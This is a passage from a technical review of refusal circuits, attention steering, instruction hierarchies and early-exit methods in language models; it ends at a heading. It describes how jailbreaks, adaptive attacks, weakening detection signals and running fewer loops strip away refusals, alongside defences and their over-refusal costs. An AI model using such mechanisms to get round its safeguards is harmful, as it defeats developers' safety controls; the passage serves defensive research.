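Frank divides the path to a refusal into detecting a topic, routing it to a policy and producing the output. Detecting a topic doesn't determine which policy the model follows. In an earlier study by Frank, a linear probe identified politically sensitive prompts in Chinese with 94% to 99% accuracy in four models, even when tested on a category of topics not in its training data. But Qwen2.5-7B answered such prompts with propaganda 94% of the time, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time.

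In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the detection signal forms in layers 15 and 16. One head in layer 17, the gate, attends to the sensitive words in a political prompt but to punctuation in the matched control. Later heads, especially in layers 22 and 23, amplify the signal that the gate has written. They attend mostly to formatting and position tokens rather than detecting the topic directly.

The usual way to find important heads misses the gate almost completely. Measured by how much each head directly favours refusal words in the output, it contributes less than 1% and ranks 292nd of 1,152. Swaps identified it instead:

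| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened when the gate is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (political topics) | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini (harmful requests) | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B (harmful requests) | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The last column is the evidence that the gate acts before the amplifiers. If they responded to the prompt independently, removing the gate would not change the amplifiers' contributions.

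The effects are reliable but small. In Qwen3-8B, none of 10,000 random reassignments of the data produced a joint score as high as the gate's, but swapping the gate closes only about 1% of the gap between the sensitive and control prompts. Frank ran the swap on only ten candidate heads in that model, so there may be other triggers. Feed-forward layers also supply about 23% of the direct push towards refusal. Phi-4-mini still refused in 32 of 33 cases without its gate, so the gate does not decide the outcome, despite its name.

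Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, found similar stages. They looked for heads that shift their attention to the one word that makes a request harmful, as when "bomb" replaces "model" in a question about building something. They then swapped the outputs of these detection heads together and measured how strongly later heads wrote along the refusal direction. In five of six models, giving the detection heads their harmless activations during a harmful request closed 20% to 35% of the gap in this signal between harmful and harmless requests. The reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. These figures are much larger than Frank's, at least partly because Chu and colleagues swapped a whole group of heads and measured an internal signal instead of the model's answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, the first swap closed only 0.7% of the gap, so its refusals must depend largely on another route.

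### What changes in larger models

Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for candidate gates. The conference abstract of *How Alignment Routes* presented the results as the same pattern in twelve models. The October 2026 version treats the gates in these nine models only as candidates, because Frank did not test whether removing them weakens later heads.

Four pairs of models from the same generation allow a comparison across size. The first column of numbers gives the largest drop in surprise per token from weakening the detection signal inside a single head:

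| Smaller and larger model | Effect of weakening one head | Gate candidate's necessity | Its depth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% | 50% → 90% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% | 47% → 88% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 1.3–2.6% | 33% → 50–79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% | 89% → 99% |

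In the last pair, weakening a single head has up to 58 times less effect in the larger model, while swaps still detect a candidate head. Larger models probably spread the computation over bands of heads, so removing one matters less. However, the two methods are hard to compare directly, because the effect of weakening a head is an absolute amount, while the necessity measured by swaps is a percentage of the gap. A smaller gap in the larger model would reduce the effect of weakening without reducing necessity.

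In every pair of models, the gate is also relatively deeper in the larger one. The best candidate in a Llama model changed from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank used 120 prompt pairs instead of 16. A defence that depends on a particular head would therefore need a new search for every model, with a large set of prompts.

### Steering the signal before the gate

Frank also used content steering at the detection layer, along the average difference between sensitive and control prompts. In Qwen3-8B, refusals of questions about Tiananmen Square fell steadily from 100% to 0% as Frank weakened the signal. The model seemed to move from refusing to evading to answering factually, but language models assigned these finer labels, and Frank treats them as exploratory.

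Strengthening the signal had the opposite effect, with a different threshold for each topic. At the highest strength, the model refused 75% of questions about Xinjiang and 50% of questions about China's internet censorship. It never refused questions about Hong Kong, giving slanted answers instead. The same content signal can therefore trigger different policies depending on the topic, so an operator who turns it up to get more refusals may get propaganda on some topics.

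Human annotators checked a sample of the labels. The automatic split between refusals and other answers was about 97% accurate for Qwen3-8B and 88% for Phi-4-mini, where it missed some refusals.

Steering the content gave much finer control than silencing the gate, which on its own barely changed what Phi-4-mini did. The comparison is unfair because the steering vector enters the residual stream, where the gate, the amplifiers and the feed-forward layers can all read it, while the ablation removes only one of these readers. A fairer test would act on all the readers at once. The ten-head ablation, which cut refusals from 33 to 8, comes closer to that.

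### When the gate misses a request

The gate can only act on what the model has detected by that depth. If a request is in a form the model hasn't decoded by then, the detection signal is weak and the gate has little to pass on. In Frank's tests with such requests, the gate's measured necessity fell by about 70% in Qwen3-8B and 99% in the other two models. A related signal sometimes appeared in deeper layers, too late for the gate to use.

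Restoring the gate's normal activation brought back 58 of 120 refusals (48%) in Phi-4-mini, compared with none without it. The refusals were counted by an automatic rule, and no human checked the counts. In Qwen3-8B the same repair restored no refusals, even with ten heads, but that model refused only nine of the 120 prompts in their ordinary form, so there was little to restore. The Phi result suggests that the later stages could still produce refusals and lacked only the trigger.

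Other attacks bypass refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the features representing harmfulness stay active in the middle layers. A detector that reads only those layers could miss requests that the model represents as harmful only in later layers.

### Strengthening the pathway

Chu and colleagues used their findings to build a defence that doubles the output of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads. In some models, they also multiplied the output of the top 1% of "safety neurons" in the feed-forward layers by 1.5. The change is permanent and needs no training. A strengthened head still attends to the same tokens but produces a larger output, so the method resembles content steering in which the head's activity determines the strength for each prompt.

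To test it against an adaptive adversary, they optimised new attack strings directly against each edited model. For harmless requests, they used 1,000 prompts that sound risky but aren't:

| Model | Safe under the new attack | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 77% → 98% | 39% → 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 53% → 87% | 69% → 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% → 62% | 32% → 48% |
| Guanaco-7B | 10% → 18% | 20% → 26% |
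| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% → 70% | 19% → 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% → 89% | 26% → 36% |

The gains are large in five of the six models, but over-refusal also rose by 6 to 17 points in every model except LLaMA-2. Mistral went from refusing a third of the harmless prompts to almost half, though Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 1.7 points on average.

LLaMA-3 ended up the safest of the six models, although swapping heads had revealed hardly any pathway from detection to refusal in it. Strengthening heads can therefore help even when the explanation for why it works is doubtful. More strengthening isn't always better, though. Against a second kind of attack, doubling the strength of LLaMA-3's detection and refusal heads raised its safe answers from 14% to 89%, but strengthening the safety neurons as well lowered them to 27%.

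## Changing where a model attends

Redirecting a head's attention can have a very different effect from disabling the head. The interventions in this section leave every head active and change only how much it attends to chosen tokens. Most safety uses increase attention to the system prompt, so that the developer's rules have more influence relative to the rest of the conversation.

A head's attention weights for one token sum to one. To boost a chosen set of tokens $S$, the method multiplies their weights by a factor $m$ and divides everything by the new total. If $S$ held a share $\pi$ of the attention before, it now holds

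$$\pi' = \frac{m\pi}{m\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose an instruction receives 10% of the attention and its weight is multiplied by 5. Its weight becomes 0.5, the other tokens' weights still sum to 0.9, and the total is 1.4. Dividing by this total gives the instruction 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, and reduces the other tokens' share from 90% to about 64%. Adding log 5, about 1.61, to the instruction's scores before the softmax gives the same result.

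| Share before | Factor 5 | Factor 20 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The extra attention has to come from somewhere, and usually it comes from the user's question.

### Which heads to steer, and how hard

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA (post-hoc attention steering), the first general method of this kind. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention on all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and renormalises, which is the same as multiplying the attention on marked tokens by 100 before renormalising. To select the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each head alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked high on all the tasks.

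On LLaMA-7B, the average score over four tasks was 67% with a plain prompt and 73% with worked examples. PASTA raised it to 86% when the attention heads were chosen without using the test task, and to 95% when the test task was used too. Putting asterisks around the important text lowered the score.

Steering every head this strongly made LLaMA-7B worse at producing the JSON data format than no steering. Even when only selected heads were steered, emphasizing one part of the prompt could make the model neglect the rest. When the instruction was to give a person's occupation as JSON, steering raised GPT-J's share of valid JSON from 29% to 92% but lowered the share with the right occupation from 25% to 19%, apparently because the model made less use of the person's biography.

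Later methods steer all heads with smaller factors. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes SpotLight, which sets a minimum share of attention for the instruction, 10% in the main tests. If a head gives the instruction only 2%, SpotLight applies a factor of 5, which raises the share to about 9%. It doesn't change heads already above 10%. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes InstABoost, which applies one fixed factor of up to 20 to every head. Both methods work without selecting heads, so PASTA's factor of 100 was probably a bigger problem than the number of heads it steered, though the models and tasks also differ.

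### Attention boosting compared with content steering

Guardieiro and colleagues tested these three methods against five kinds of content steering on Llama-3-8B. The tasks included adopting a persona, expressing an emotion, answering factual questions and avoiding toxic language. Success rates, averaged within each group of tasks, were:

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
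| Written instruction only | 86.0% | 69.3% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Best content method for the group | 58.5% | 52.7% | 59.0% | 48.0% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 62.5% | 62.0% |

InstABoost beats the best content method in every column, but so does the plain instruction with no steering. Boosting adds 19 points to the instruction on emotion, 6.5 on persona, where the margins of error overlap, and nothing on the other two. The table is mainly evidence that a written instruction works better than a vector for behaviours that are easy to put into words. It provides little evidence about behaviours that nobody can state in a sentence, and Guardieiro and colleagues note that they tested only simple instructions. Content steering scored highest on a further group of tasks, but these measured whether steering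 could override refusals, which is not a defence.

The two kinds of steering also fail differently. When asked to define art in a sad tone, the model stayed fluent under content steering at a strength of 0.4, but at 0.6 it repeated phrases about grief and loss without forming sentences. With SpotLight at a target of 40%, it wrote grammatical sentences about how sad it felt instead of addressing the question. With InstABoost at a factor of 19, it still addressed the question but lost some fluency.

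This is partly because a head's output after renormalising is still a weighted average of vectors the model computed from the prompt, whereas adding a steering vector can push activations far outside their usual range. The average can still effectively leave out the question if the instruction receives nearly all the weight.

Interventions on control pathways and on represented content overlap. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that steering a token's representation also changes how much attention that token receives.

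### Scaling the values instead

In the worked example, multiplying the instruction's value vectors by 5 would give the instruction a weight of 0.5 against 0.9 for everything else, the same ratio as attention boosting gives. The only difference within that head is that the output is larger, because the weights are not divided by their total of 1.4. Yet by the definitions used here, attention boosting acts on a control pathway, while scaling the value vectors acts on content.

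*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on cases where the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions, such as to answer in different languages. Its method, V-Steer, measures how much each instruction contributes to the next token through each attention head. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user's by 0.25.

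Without steering, three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt in 4% to 18% of cases. Adding a sentence telling the model to always follow the constraint raised this to at most 32%. Attention steering reached 58% to 79%, and V-Steer reached 70% to 92%. V-Steer is also faster, because models store the values of earlier tokens, so one edit lasts for the whole answer. Attention steering has to act at every new token and can't use the fastest attention software. It took 2.4 times as long per token as generation without steering, while V-Steer took 1.01 times as long.

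The safety results are weaker. On the safety tasks of IHEval, a broader test of conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 15% to 39% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 11% to 30%. The best training methods reached 86% and 61%. On two safety tasks where the instructions did not conflict, steering Llama lowered the scores by 8.6 and 7.5 points. Zeng and colleagues found that extreme settings could raise safety scores just by making the output degenerate.

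### Long conversations

A system prompt loses influence as a conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts. Within eight rounds, the tested copy had drifted from its own prompt and begun to adopt its partner's. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work that finds the same decline across several model architectures.

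Dilution is the simplest explanation. If a model attended equally to every token, a 100-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention after 900 more tokens and 1% after 9,900. In real models, the decline is less regular. Li and colleagues found that in the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model was writing and dropped sharply between turns.

The proposed remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, to a power $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32% and a share of 1% becomes 10%, so the proportional increase is larger when the share is smaller. For the same drop in score on the knowledge test MMLU, split-softmax kept LLaMA2-chat-70B following its instructions at least as well as repeating the system prompt did. Split-softmax was more effective early in the conversation, and repetition was more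 effective later.

SpotLight gave similar results over five turns. Unsteered models' accuracy at following instructions fell by 18.2% on average, and SpotLight cut the drop to 9.3%. Repeating the instructions every turn limited the drop to around 5% and required no access to the model's internals, although accuracy was higher with SpotLight. Repetition is the obvious first thing to try for a developer who can spare the context, and it can be combined with SpotLight.

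Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested a boost that grows with the length of the context. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was told to answer only in French, 31% of its long answers were entirely in French without the boost and 94% with it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant boost of the same average size worked as well on this larger model, which repeated the instruction in its answers less often than with the growing boost. In eight-turn conversations, the gain was only a trend. On another small model, the boost raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by 2.6% at half strength and 16% at full strength.

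### Refusals and over-refusal

A more direct test for safety is whether increasing a model's attention to a rule about harmful requests makes it refuse them. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote system prompts that listed harmful topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to requests about them. On 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, SpotLight raised refusals by 6.2% on average over seven models, and use of the exact wording by 9.7%. The models also answered harmless requests that resembled harmful ones 2% more often on average, though two models answered them slightly less often.

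Stronger steering made the models refuse more often and answer noticeably fewer harmless requests. PASTA, which uses a fixed factor, made two of the models refuse every harmless request in the set.

This is expected, because a fixed boost amplifies the rule on every request. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) report in *The Safety Operator* that even at normal strength, a one-sentence safety instruction cut Gemma 3 1B's attack success rate from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 19.6%. They tried to lower both rates by optimising the instruction with a training objective that strengthens its effect on harmful requests and suppresses it on harmless ones. Some of the optimised instructions lowered both.

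### Marking the tokens

These methods don't need a concept vector or a set of contrasting prompts, but someone has to specify which tokens matter. This is easy for a system prompt, because the chat format marks where it begins and ends. For V-Steer, marking whole messages usually worked about as well as marking only the conflicting instructions, but in one setting it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 79% to 49%. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%, because V-Steer suppresses the user's message, which contains the question. Milder suppression lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised compliance in one conflict test from 7% to 61%.

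Other methods automatically select the text to emphasize. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) has the model pick out the key sentence and then steers attention to it. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) uses program analysis to find the relevant lines of code. Letting the model choose is risky when the text comes from a stranger, who can write sentences that look important.

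Untrusted text can draw a model's attention even when it wasn't designed to. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased notes in an agent's memory pulled attention away from the context relevant to its task. Replacing words that the notes shared with the task reduced the resulting tool-use errors from 0.331 to 0.237 on the paper's scale, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect. A defence that reduces attention to the whole memory would also lose any useful information in it.

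*Attention Slipping* (2025) proposes a defence against jailbreaks that needs no marks. It sharpens every attention pattern by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, turns weights of 50%, 30% and 20% into 66%, 24% and 11%. The idea is that jailbreaks draw attention away from the harmful part of a request, and sharpening can bring it back. But sharpening favours the text a head already attends to most, which in a successful attack could be the attacker's.

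A developer can also build the priority into the model. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) trains extra layers that give the system prompt a separate route into a frozen model. Results varied by task, and placing the layers later generally made the model follow the system prompt more closely.

### More attention is not compliance

Attention weights show which tokens a head reads from, but not how the model uses that information. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) examined robot-control models in episodes where they had failed and then received a correction. The correction got between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction. Even in the models that attended to both about equally, an accurate correction did not clearly help more than one with the opposite meaning.

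Attention can also understate a prompt's influence. Xiang found that information from the prompt reaches later tokens partly through the tokens in between, which already contain some of it. A method that reserves 10% of the attention for the system prompt therefore doesn't guarantee it any particular influence on the answer.

Guardieiro and colleagues give a theoretical estimate of how much protection a boost adds, treating the instruction and the rest of the prompt as competing rules. If $a$ instruction rules and $b$ competing rules apply, a boost by a factor $m$ raises the influence an attacker needs by about

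$$\frac{am + b}{a + b}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and a factor of 5, that is 1.4, far less than 5. In a small model trained on logic puzzles, larger boosts did force an attacker to repeat the disruptive text more often, while accuracy on ordinary puzzles fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

An adaptive adversary could weaken the boosted instruction by adding more competing text. Under uniform attention, five times as much competing text would reduce the instruction's share of attention in the first example from 36% back to 10%. SpotLight would raise its factor to compensate, since it recalculates the share at every token. Raising the factor would not help against a short message that leads the model to treat the instruction as not applying.

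## Stopping computation early

Attention steering leaves unwanted text in the computation and gives other text more weight to counter it. Stopping early instead ends the computation before the unwanted text has had its full effect. This helps if the harmful influence arrives late, after the model has done the useful work, but backfires if the late steps produce a refusal.

### Copying false examples

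The safety case for exiting at an early layer began with a study of how models imitate mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to classify. In the version with false labels, every example of a given class had the same wrong label. For instance, all the positive film reviews might be labelled negative and all the negative ones positive. The researchers read out the model's prediction after each layer.

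Through the early layers, accuracy was much the same with true and false examples. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy then tended to keep rising with true examples and to fall with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, because the model would have answered better if it had stopped sooner. To find the cause, they silenced different parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and averaged accuracy over 14 datasets:

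| Silenced after layer 16 | False examples | True examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward networks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Silencing the late heads alone gave almost the entire benefit, at a cost of about one point when the examples were true.

GPT-J is the most favourable case. The same treatment raised GPT2-XL's accuracy with false examples from 42.0% to 44.6% and GPT-NeoX's from 45.2% to 46.1%, with standard errors of about 1.5 points, so the second gain could be chance. All 11 models did better at some intermediate layer than at the last one, but the best layer differed between models.

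The heads responsible work by matching and copying. In a toy dataset with three categories, the false examples label vegetables as "sport". When the model reaches "beet", some late heads attend to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and they raise the probability of "sport". Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads and find them with a score:

$$\text{PM} = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{K-1}$$

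Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the attention on labels of earlier items from the same class, $A_{\text{other}}$ is the attention on all other labels, and $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes, a head that puts 60% of its attention on matching labels and 20% on all other labels scores 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over equally common classes scores zero.

Silencing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average. Silencing five random heads made little difference. The researchers picked the heads using only the toy dataset, so the same heads copy false labels in film reviews, news and other tasks. On the toy data, these heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's, while the difference for random heads was almost zero.

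Halawi and colleagues suggest that this happens so late because the model computes whether each example is correct only around the layer where the accuracies diverge, so only later heads can attend to that information. The matching scores rise around the same layers, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Early exit recovers the model's default answer, so it helps only when that answer is good. When the researchers replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", stopping early no longer beat chance, because those letters mean nothing without the examples. The five heads also leave most of the gap unexplained. A preliminary test found the same late decline with prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), but the rest of the evidence concerns classification errors, not harmful requests.

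### Choosing the exit with a risk limit

A fixed exit layer also discards the benefit of good examples. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, let the exit vary with the input. For a question $x$ with context $c$, the model exits at the first layer $\ell$ where its most likely answer reaches a threshold probability $\lambda$:

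$$\hat y = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k\, p_\ell(k \mid x, c) & \text{at the first } \ell \text{ with } \max_k p_\ell(k \mid x, c) \ge \lambda \\ \arg\max_k\, p_L(k \mid x) & \text{if no layer reaches } \lambda \end{cases}$$

In the second case, the model answers again from its last layer $L$ without seeing the context. The model can exit only in the second half of the network, because earlier layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

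To choose $\lambda$, Wynn and colleagues define the loss on a question as the error with context minus the error without it. The loss is 1 if the context spoils a correct answer, −1 if it fixes a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. An operator sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the average loss. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test tries candidate values of $\lambda$ on calibration questions with known answers, and accepts only those whose true average loss is below $\varepsilon$ with a chosen level of confidence.

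Learn-then-Test requires losses between 0 and 1. For losses between $a$ and $b$, Wynn and colleagues rescale both the loss and the tolerance:

$$\ell' = \frac{\ell - a}{b - a}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon - a}{b - a} = \frac{0.05 - (-1)}{1 - (-1)} = 0.525$$

Rescaling changes losses of −1, 0 and 1 to 0, 0.5 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.05 to 0.525. Suppose the context spoils 120 of 1,000 calibration answers and fixes 100. The average loss is 0.02, or 0.51 after rescaling, which is under the 0.525 limit if we ignore the margin that the test adds for sampling error. Earlier methods set negative losses to zero, which would raise the average before rescaling to 0.12. That exceeds the 0.05 tolerance, so the procedure would reject the threshold.

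Rescaling lets the model use good context, but it also lets gains on some questions offset damage on others. In this example, the threshold passes even though the context made 12% of the answers worse. An operator who cares more about the worst answers than about the average would want the older, stricter version.

Wynn and colleagues tested the method on eight classification tasks with four versions of Llama, and on reading-comprehension questions with T5-Large. The average loss stayed within the tolerance throughout. At a tolerance of 0.05 on the classification tasks, the models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with the older version.

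The fallback to no context was rare, though it was more common with misleading passages than with helpful ones. In the reading test, it occurred for 3.0% of questions with a misleading passage and 0.9% of questions with a helpful one. When it occurred for a misleading passage, the answer without context was better 71% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose that at the chosen threshold good context has an average loss of −0.20 and bad context 0.28. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.04, which meets a tolerance of 0.05. If four fifths of the contexts are bad, the average rises to 0.18 with the same model and threshold. Similarly, Wynn and colleagues found that the loss on false examples alone could exceed the tolerance, even with the stricter method. An attacker changes the distribution on purpose, and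 can also search for context that makes the model confidently wrong at the first permitted exit. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no strong guarantee for specific worst-case prompts.

### Fewer loops and refusal

None of these tests measured refusals. The most direct evidence on how depth affects refusals comes from recurrent-depth models, which run the same block of layers several times. The operator sets the number of loops when the model runs, and may lower it to save money. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, measured what happens on 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The Ouro models below normally use four loops:

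| Model | Loops | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 78% | 87% | 4% | 5% |
| | 2 | 69% | 71% | 21% | 6% |
| | 1 | 31% | 31% | 62% | 17% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80% | 89% | 4% | 5% |
| | 2 | 78% | 86% | 5% | 6% |
| | 1 | 52% | 60% | 34% | 13% |

The smaller model kept most of its mathematical ability at half depth but answered about five times as many harmful requests. An operator who checked only the maths scores would miss the increase in harmful answers. The larger model barely changed at half depth and lost many of its refusals only when stopped after one loop.

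Models run for too few loops often write broken text, so Azizi and colleagues removed repetitive answers before scoring. At one loop, this filter kept only 98 of the smaller model's 260 answers to harmful requests, which makes that result uncertain, but it kept 96% of the larger model's. The claim that refusal disappears faster than other abilities is less secure, because the difference was statistically clear in only one of the three models they compared.

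Stopping early reduced refusal much more than it reduced information about harm. After a single loop, a linear probe on the smaller model's activations scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 96.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% at full depth. But the refusal direction after one loop still differed from the full-depth direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.49 in the smaller model and 0.84 in the larger one. The larger model also kept more of its refusals.

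Azizi and colleagues then tried content steering as a repair. Adding the refusal direction to the smaller model at one loop raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91%, and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In two other models, it raised both rates by similar amounts, so the models refused more but did not get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Unlike the looped models, two ordinary dense models lost more of their mathematical ability than of their refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 63% of its mathematical ability and 89% of its refusal gap. The results for looped models therefore don't show that exiting a dense model a few layers early would remove refusals first.

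Letting the model set its own depth didn't help. Ouro has a small component that determines when further loops are unnecessary, and at the setting that stops earliest, the model used 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. Even a rule given the correct harmful or harmless label did little better than one fixed depth for all requests, because requests of the same kind needed different numbers of loops.

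Training helped more. Ordinary safety training adjusts the output of the last loop. After this training, Ouro-1.4B, a model without the extra reasoning training, answered only 1% of harmful requests at one loop, but it also refused 87% of harmless ones. When Azizi and colleagues applied the same training at a randomly chosen loop for each example, refusals of harmless requests fell to 59% at one loop and 28% at two. Those rates are still too high for a useful assistant, but the method did not reduce math accuracy at full depth. It worked better on Huginn-0125, which normally runs about 32 loops. With ordinary safety training, Huginn answered 3% of harmful requests at full depth and 19% at four loops. With training at random depths, it answered at most 4% at any depth.

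More loops can also make a model easier to jailbreak, though. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested Ouro at every depth with three automated jailbreak methods. Plain harmful requests succeeded less often as the number of loops rose, in line with the other results, but jailbreak attempts sometimes succeeded more often. Several safety-trained versions of Ouro-1.4B resisted well at two loops and much worse at three and four, while Ouro-2.6B was weakest at three. Prompts optimised for one depth often worked at another.

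Their defence, SafeBridge, trains a separate scaling and shift for each of the later loops and passes the state after the second loop directly to later ones. It also penalises the model for becoming less safe from one loop to the next. Averaged over all attacks and depths, SafeBridge cut attack success from 50% to 5% for the smaller model and from 66% to 10% for the larger one. Standard preference training cut it to 21% and 45%. With SafeBridge, about a quarter of attacks on the larger model still succeeded if the attacker could try prompts built for all four depths. Wang and colleagues describe one collection of attacks per model size, apparently reused for each trained version, so these figures don't show how well SafeBridge would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

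### When written reasoning is finished

Stopping a written reasoning trace early raises a similar problem, since someone has to decide when the model has reasoned enough. Much of a typical trace is unnecessary. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that removing the last quarter of the reasoning barely reduced accuracy. When only the first quarter was kept, nearly half of the originally correct solutions were still correct, and some wrong answers became right.

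One way to decide when to stop a model early is to interrupt it at intervals, ask for its current answer and stop it when several answers in a row agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) show in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* why this is unreliable. On one mathematics problem, a model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten consecutive interruptions, but reached the correct answer, 46, when left to continue.

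A model asked for an answer partway through its reasoning has to give one, even if its reasoning hasn't settled on anything. Mo and colleagues tested this by asking for the answer in two different wordings at the same point. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Across 1,500 reasoning traces from one model, answers at the first point of agreement were correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% after complete reasoning.

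Stricter agreement rules didn't solve the problem. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 of them on two models and three sets of competition problems. None met even the loosest of their preset limits, a saving of at least 30% of tokens with a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. One rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but about one stop in nine locked in an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and only 16 kept the model from abandoning a correct answer.

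A rule based on confidence did much better. It prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops the reasoning if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. The rule saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy, and it also passed on two models that the researchers had not used in development. When they applied the agreement test at the same breaks, it still lost 3.8 points and saved only 10% of the tokens, so the confidence rule's better result came mainly from measuring confidence rather than from where it interrupted the model.

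Researchers have added statistical guarantees to such rules, but these have the same weakness as the guarantees for layer exit. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use Learn-then-Test to limit the share of questions that a model would answer correctly with full reasoning but gets wrong when stopped early. With the limit set at 5%, rules calibrated on one task and used on another exceeded it in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Recalibrating on the new task brought the share back under the limit every time. A fixed token budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average, nearly as many as the 22.7% saved by a trained stopping rule.

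*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe to predict, at words such as "wait" and "hmm", whether stopping there would give a correct answer. It then sets the threshold using only the stopping points that would have been correct, so that, say, 90% of them pass. The resulting guarantee limits how many good stopping points the rule misses, but not how many bad ones it accepts. If 90 of 100 good points pass and so do 60 of 100 bad ones, 40% of the stops are wrong. Akgül and colleagues also reuse thresholds from mathematics on other tasks. The method cut 40% to 65% of the tokens on a set of school maths problems without losing accuracy, but this result does not follow from the guarantee.

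*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev et al., 2026) avoids calibrated thresholds because they may not transfer. It trains a classifier on the model's activations to detect when the final answer has first appeared, and stops the reasoning once most of the classifier's last ten predictions are positive. This shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average across four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

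### Refusals with less reasoning

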